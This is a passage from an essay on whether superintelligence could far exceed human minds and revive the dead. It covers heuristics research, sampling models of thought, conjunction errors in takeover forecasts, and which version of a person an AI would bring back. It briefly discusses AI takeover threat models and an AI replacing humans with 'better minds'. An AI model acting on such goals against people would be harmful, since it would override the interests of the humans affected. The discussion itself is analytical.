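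This loss would be smaller if the AI filled the rest of the universe with something worthwhile, and some people argue that better minds would be worth more than human ones. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would welcome a future full of strange and varied minds. But they expect most possible superintelligences to have no interest in this variety, and to use up the resources other civilisations would have needed to exist.

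## Objections that start from the flaws of human thinking

Greenblatt and Levin reached most of their estimates about an AI takeover by intuition, and psychologists have documented errors in human intuition since the 1970s. Some critics use these errors to argue against the claims that a superintelligence could far exceed human minds and could revive people. They ask why anyone should trust error-prone minds to reason about superintelligence, why a superintelligence would want to run such minds again, and which version of an inconsistent person it would bring back. The answers depend partly on whether people's errors are defects.

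### Are mental shortcuts mistakes?

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but lead to predictable errors, or biases. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in a group that saw the number 10 and 45% in a group that saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring, because people seem to start from a number and adjust it too little. Experienced researchers made similar kinds of errors when they relied on intuition.

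In *Homo Heuristicus*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) object to the assumption that shortcuts are always second best. They describe a rule called take-the-best, which can be used to guess which of two cities is larger. It goes through a list of yes-or-no facts, starting with the most reliable, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. It stops at the first fact that is true of only one city and picks that city. Researchers tested the rule on 20 sets of data against multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the facts together. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 facts, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression fitted the existing data more closely, but take-the-best was better at predicting new cases.

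A standard result in statistics explains how this can happen:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average, variance is how much they depend on which cases it learned from, and noise is the randomness that no method can predict. A simple rule may have more bias but so much less variance that its total error is smaller. When Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to 30 daily temperatures from London, very flexible curves fit those days most closely but predicted the other days less accurately than simpler curves did.

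Thinking less can therefore be better even when thinking takes no time or effort. This limits what a faster machine can gain when data are scarce. But a machine can use simple rules too, and check which one predicts best. The tests compared methods on a computer, so they don't show how often people choose the right shortcut. Take-the-best also lost to a more laborious version of itself in one artificial setting that Gigerenzer and Brighton built.

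Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, offer another defence of human shortcuts. A person with limited time and brainpower should use whichever rule has the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort.

If anchoring comes from a sensible trade-off of this kind, people should adjust more when errors are penalised and less when taking time is. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this by asking people to predict when a commuter's bus would leave. People moved 50.7% of the way from their first guess to the true answer when time was free, but only 31.0% when they were charged for it. Charging them for errors raised the figure from 31.6% to 50.1%. Nobody could expect to reach 100%, because the delays were partly random. In a second experiment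 the researchers supplied the starting number, as the wheel had, and the charges still made a difference. That conflicts with Tversky and Kahneman's finding about payment.

Only 24 people remained in the first analysis and 43 in the second. The results show that people change their effort in the right direction, but not that they choose the best amount. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they cite research in which people gathered more evidence than was worthwhile before deciding. People's shortcuts probably serve them well most of the time but still leave them open to being misled by a wheel of fortune.

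### When one thought is enough

In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues asked how long a person should think before choosing between two options. They treated thinking as taking mental samples, each an imagined way things might be. For example, someone choosing between a bridge and a tunnel to the airport might picture the traffic once or many times.

Suppose a woman has an hour to answer as many two-way questions as she can, and loses nothing for wrong answers. Entering an answer takes her five seconds. Each mental sample takes one second and points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. If she takes three samples and goes with the majority, she is right

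0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of the time, and with five samples she is right 83.7% of the time. But the longer she thinks, the fewer questions she answers. The last column of the table is for a machine that takes samples a hundred times faster but enters answers no faster than she does.

| Samples per question | Chance of being right | Her right answers per hour | The machine's right answers per hour |
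|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 360 | 360 |
| 1 | 70% | 420 | 503 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 353 | 561 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 301 | 597 |
| 25 | 98.3% | 118 | 674 |

She does best by stopping after one sample, even though this makes her wrong on 30% of the questions. The machine does best with 25 samples. Vul and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged over easy and hard questions. One sample is best if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains and acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. The best number of samples rises as sampling gets faster.

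The woman makes the best possible use of a slow mind and still gets 254 fewer right answers an hour than the machine. A mind can therefore be well adapted to its limits without being near the ceiling. Lieder and Griffiths define the resource-rational mind as the best one that a human brain could run, so even a proof that people had such minds wouldn't show what other hardware could do. Griffiths illustrates the difference with the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using methods that would fit in a short booklet. Computers have found solutions of 20 moves or fewer for every starting position, but storing them takes a gigantic table. A person is therefore better off with the booklet, even though a machine with enough memory is better off with the table.

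The example also shows that speed alone may add little. The machine thinks a hundred times faster but gets only 60% more right answers, because entering each answer still takes five seconds. It can't get more than 720 right in an hour, however fast it thinks.

Treating each sample as new evidence about the world also overstates the machine's advantage. In Vul and colleagues' model, the samples come from what a person already believes. If those beliefs give one answer a 70% chance of being correct, then 78.4% is only the chance that most of three samples favor that answer. The chance that the final choice is correct is 58% with one sample and 61% with three, and it can't exceed 70% with any number of samples. To do better, the machine needs new information, and Dominitz and Manski stress that it may need a different kind.

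### Can flawed minds trust their own arguments?

One objection is that people reason so badly that their reasoning about superintelligence is worthless. Tversky and Kahneman's findings give this objection some force. People feel most confident when all their information points the same way, even if it is unreliable. In most studies, when people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of a quantity, about 30% of the ranges missed it. Nobody has experience of superintelligence to correct such overconfidence, and a detailed story about a superintelligence may seem likely because it is coherent.

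People also tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most chose the seven draws, although the chance of success is only

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%.

A scenario such as *AI 2027* has far more than seven steps, and few of them are 90% likely, so its chance of coming true in detail is tiny, even if each step sounds plausible.

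But the scale-gap claim doesn't depend on any such story. It would be true if machines could far exceed people in any of several ways, for instance by thinking faster, by sharing what they learn, or by working in huge numbers. People make the opposite error about claims of this kind. Most of them preferred an even bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although the chance of success there is

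1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%.

Unlike the draws, the advantages of digital minds aren't independent of one another, and a single one might not be enough for superintelligence. Still, showing that one route is unlikely weakens the scale-gap claim much less than it would weaken a forecast that depends on every step happening.

If human thinking is full of errors that a better mind could avoid, it has some room for improvement, so a critic can't easily use those errors to argue that nothing could be much better. Some of the evidence, such as chess engines' wins and proofs that a computer has checked line by line, also doesn't rely on anyone's intuition.

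These objections still give good reason to distrust precise numbers. People have little feedback on how large the gap is, when machines will cross it and what they will want. Turchin's 2% for the value of keeping humans as insurance came from multiplying guesses of 10%, and someone who started from 1% would have got a very different answer. But this uncertainty doesn't make the future safer. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to underestimate the chance that a complex system such as a nuclear reactor will fail, because one faulty part is enough. They also warned that people may overlook dangers that are hard to imagine.

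The objection weakens the revival claim more, because revival depends on several conditions. The brain or the records have to contain enough information, someone has to be able to read it, the reconstructed mind has to work, and it has to count as the same person. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance, all of them would hold about 24% of the time. That estimate leaves out whether anyone would choose to revive people.

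### Why not build better minds?

If human minds are so limited, a superintelligence might seem to have no reason to run them. The computers that could hold a city of revived people could instead run minds that think faster, remember everything and never lose their temper. Using them to revive the dead would be a waste, like using today's best data centers to simulate ants.

Research on human limits strengthens this objection. Griffiths argues that people split problems into subgoals because they lack the computing power to plan all the way to the end. A machine with enough computing power wouldn't need to, which may be why Go experts find some AI moves alien. An emulated person would keep habits suited to a small, fixed brain even on a computer without those limits. That would be a poor design for most purposes, so a superintelligence could probably build better minds from the same resources,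 as the objection claims.

A superintelligence might value particular people, in which case better minds would not be a substitute for them. The objection assumes that it would instead value minds for their ability. A hospital will treat an eighty-year-old man even if the same money could help a couple have a child, who would probably live much longer and might be cleverer. If the man's wife asks the doctors to save him, she wants him in particular to live, however capable someone else might be.

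So the objection is about the AI's goals. An AI that wanted minds only as tools would have no use for revived people, and removing their flaws would hardly change that. An AI that wanted as much intelligence or happiness as possible wouldn't revive them either. But an AI that cared about certain people, or had agreed to bring them back for someone who did, would revive them. It could still use nearly all its other resources for better minds, since keeping people as uploads would take a very small share of the resources it could reach.

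Believers in revival therefore can't rely on an AI's general goodwill towards minds, because an AI that wanted the universe to contain the best possible lives could have a strong moral reason to replace people. An AI that respected people's wishes might revive those who arranged to have their brains preserved, since they asked to come back. That reason wouldn't apply to a medieval farmer who never asked, and whom the AI could reconstruct only from village records.

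### Which version of a person to revive

People contradict themselves, forget what they wanted and act against their own plans, so some critics doubt that there is any definite person for a model to match. In Park and colleagues' study, people changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks.

Discovering what someone really wants is harder still. Suppose a man picks cake over fruit on 80% of his visits to a café. He may prefer cake and make a mistake one time in five, or he may prefer fruit and give in to temptation four times in five. Both theories predict the same choices, so we can't tell which is right from his choices alone, however many we record.

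*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses this problem for AI systems that try to learn what people want. Developers could give such a system a list of known biases or let it learn people's biases along with their preferences, but it can't learn both correctly without some assumption about which errors people make. The paper suggests assuming that people's errors come from using limited mental resources sensibly. On that assumption, if the man takes cake when he is in a hurry and fruit when he has time to think, he probably prefers fruit. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that other alignment proposals have taken up the idea, partly because people may not have rational preferences at all. In that case, there might be no answer to what the man really wants.

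But copying someone doesn't require knowing which theory is true. An emulation that reproduced the café customer's brain would also choose cake about 80% of the time either way. Inconsistent choices make a copy harder to test, but there is still a pattern of choices for it to match.

A reconstruction from records is more likely to lose a person's errors. Toubia and colleagues' digital twins, for instance, were unaffected by a misleading number that had swayed the people they imitated. An AI that filled the gaps in someone's records with sensible guesses might produce a wiser and more consistent person than the one who died. To avoid this, the AI would have to add the person's mistakes deliberately, but most of them would have left no record.

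Once a person can be copied, someone has to decide which flaws the copy should keep. Few people would object to repairing damage from a stroke or from the preservation itself. A tendency to anchor on the first number one hears seems almost as easy to give up. A harder case is a woman's lifelong fear of running out of money, which began in a poor childhood and shaped her career and marriage. Removing it might make her happier, but it would also remove the reason for much of what she remembers doing. After enough such changes, it is doubtful whether she would still be the same person.

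Some flaws might change without any editing. If people anchor because thinking takes time, an emulation that ran a hundred times faster could think longer before each answer and might anchor less. But Lieder and Griffiths believe that people mostly rely on rules supplied by evolution and experience, rather than working out each time how long to think. An emulation could keep following those rules out of habit after the reason for them had gone.

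The person is the obvious one to decide what to repair. People could leave instructions before they died, as they do now about medical treatment, but they might not foresee what would be possible or how they would feel about it. It seems better to repair only clear damage and whatever the person asked to have repaired, then wake them and let them choose the rest. Keeping the original scan would let them undo a change they regretted. Relatives know the person well, but they may want the person to come back easier to live with than before. An AI that decided by predicting the person's wishes would run into the problem of the cake again, because it would have to judge which of those wishes were mistakes.

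Waiting for the person to decide works badly when the flaw affects the decision. Someone revived in a deep depression might refuse treatment because of it, and an addict might ask to keep the addiction. Doctors already face such cases, but they can't rewrite a patient's character overnight. Dementia is harder still, because a man who died after ten years of it might have wanted to come back as he was at sixty, but his brain may no longer hold enough information to show what he was like then. An AI could fill the gaps from letters and photographs, but he would have no way to tell which memories it had guessed.
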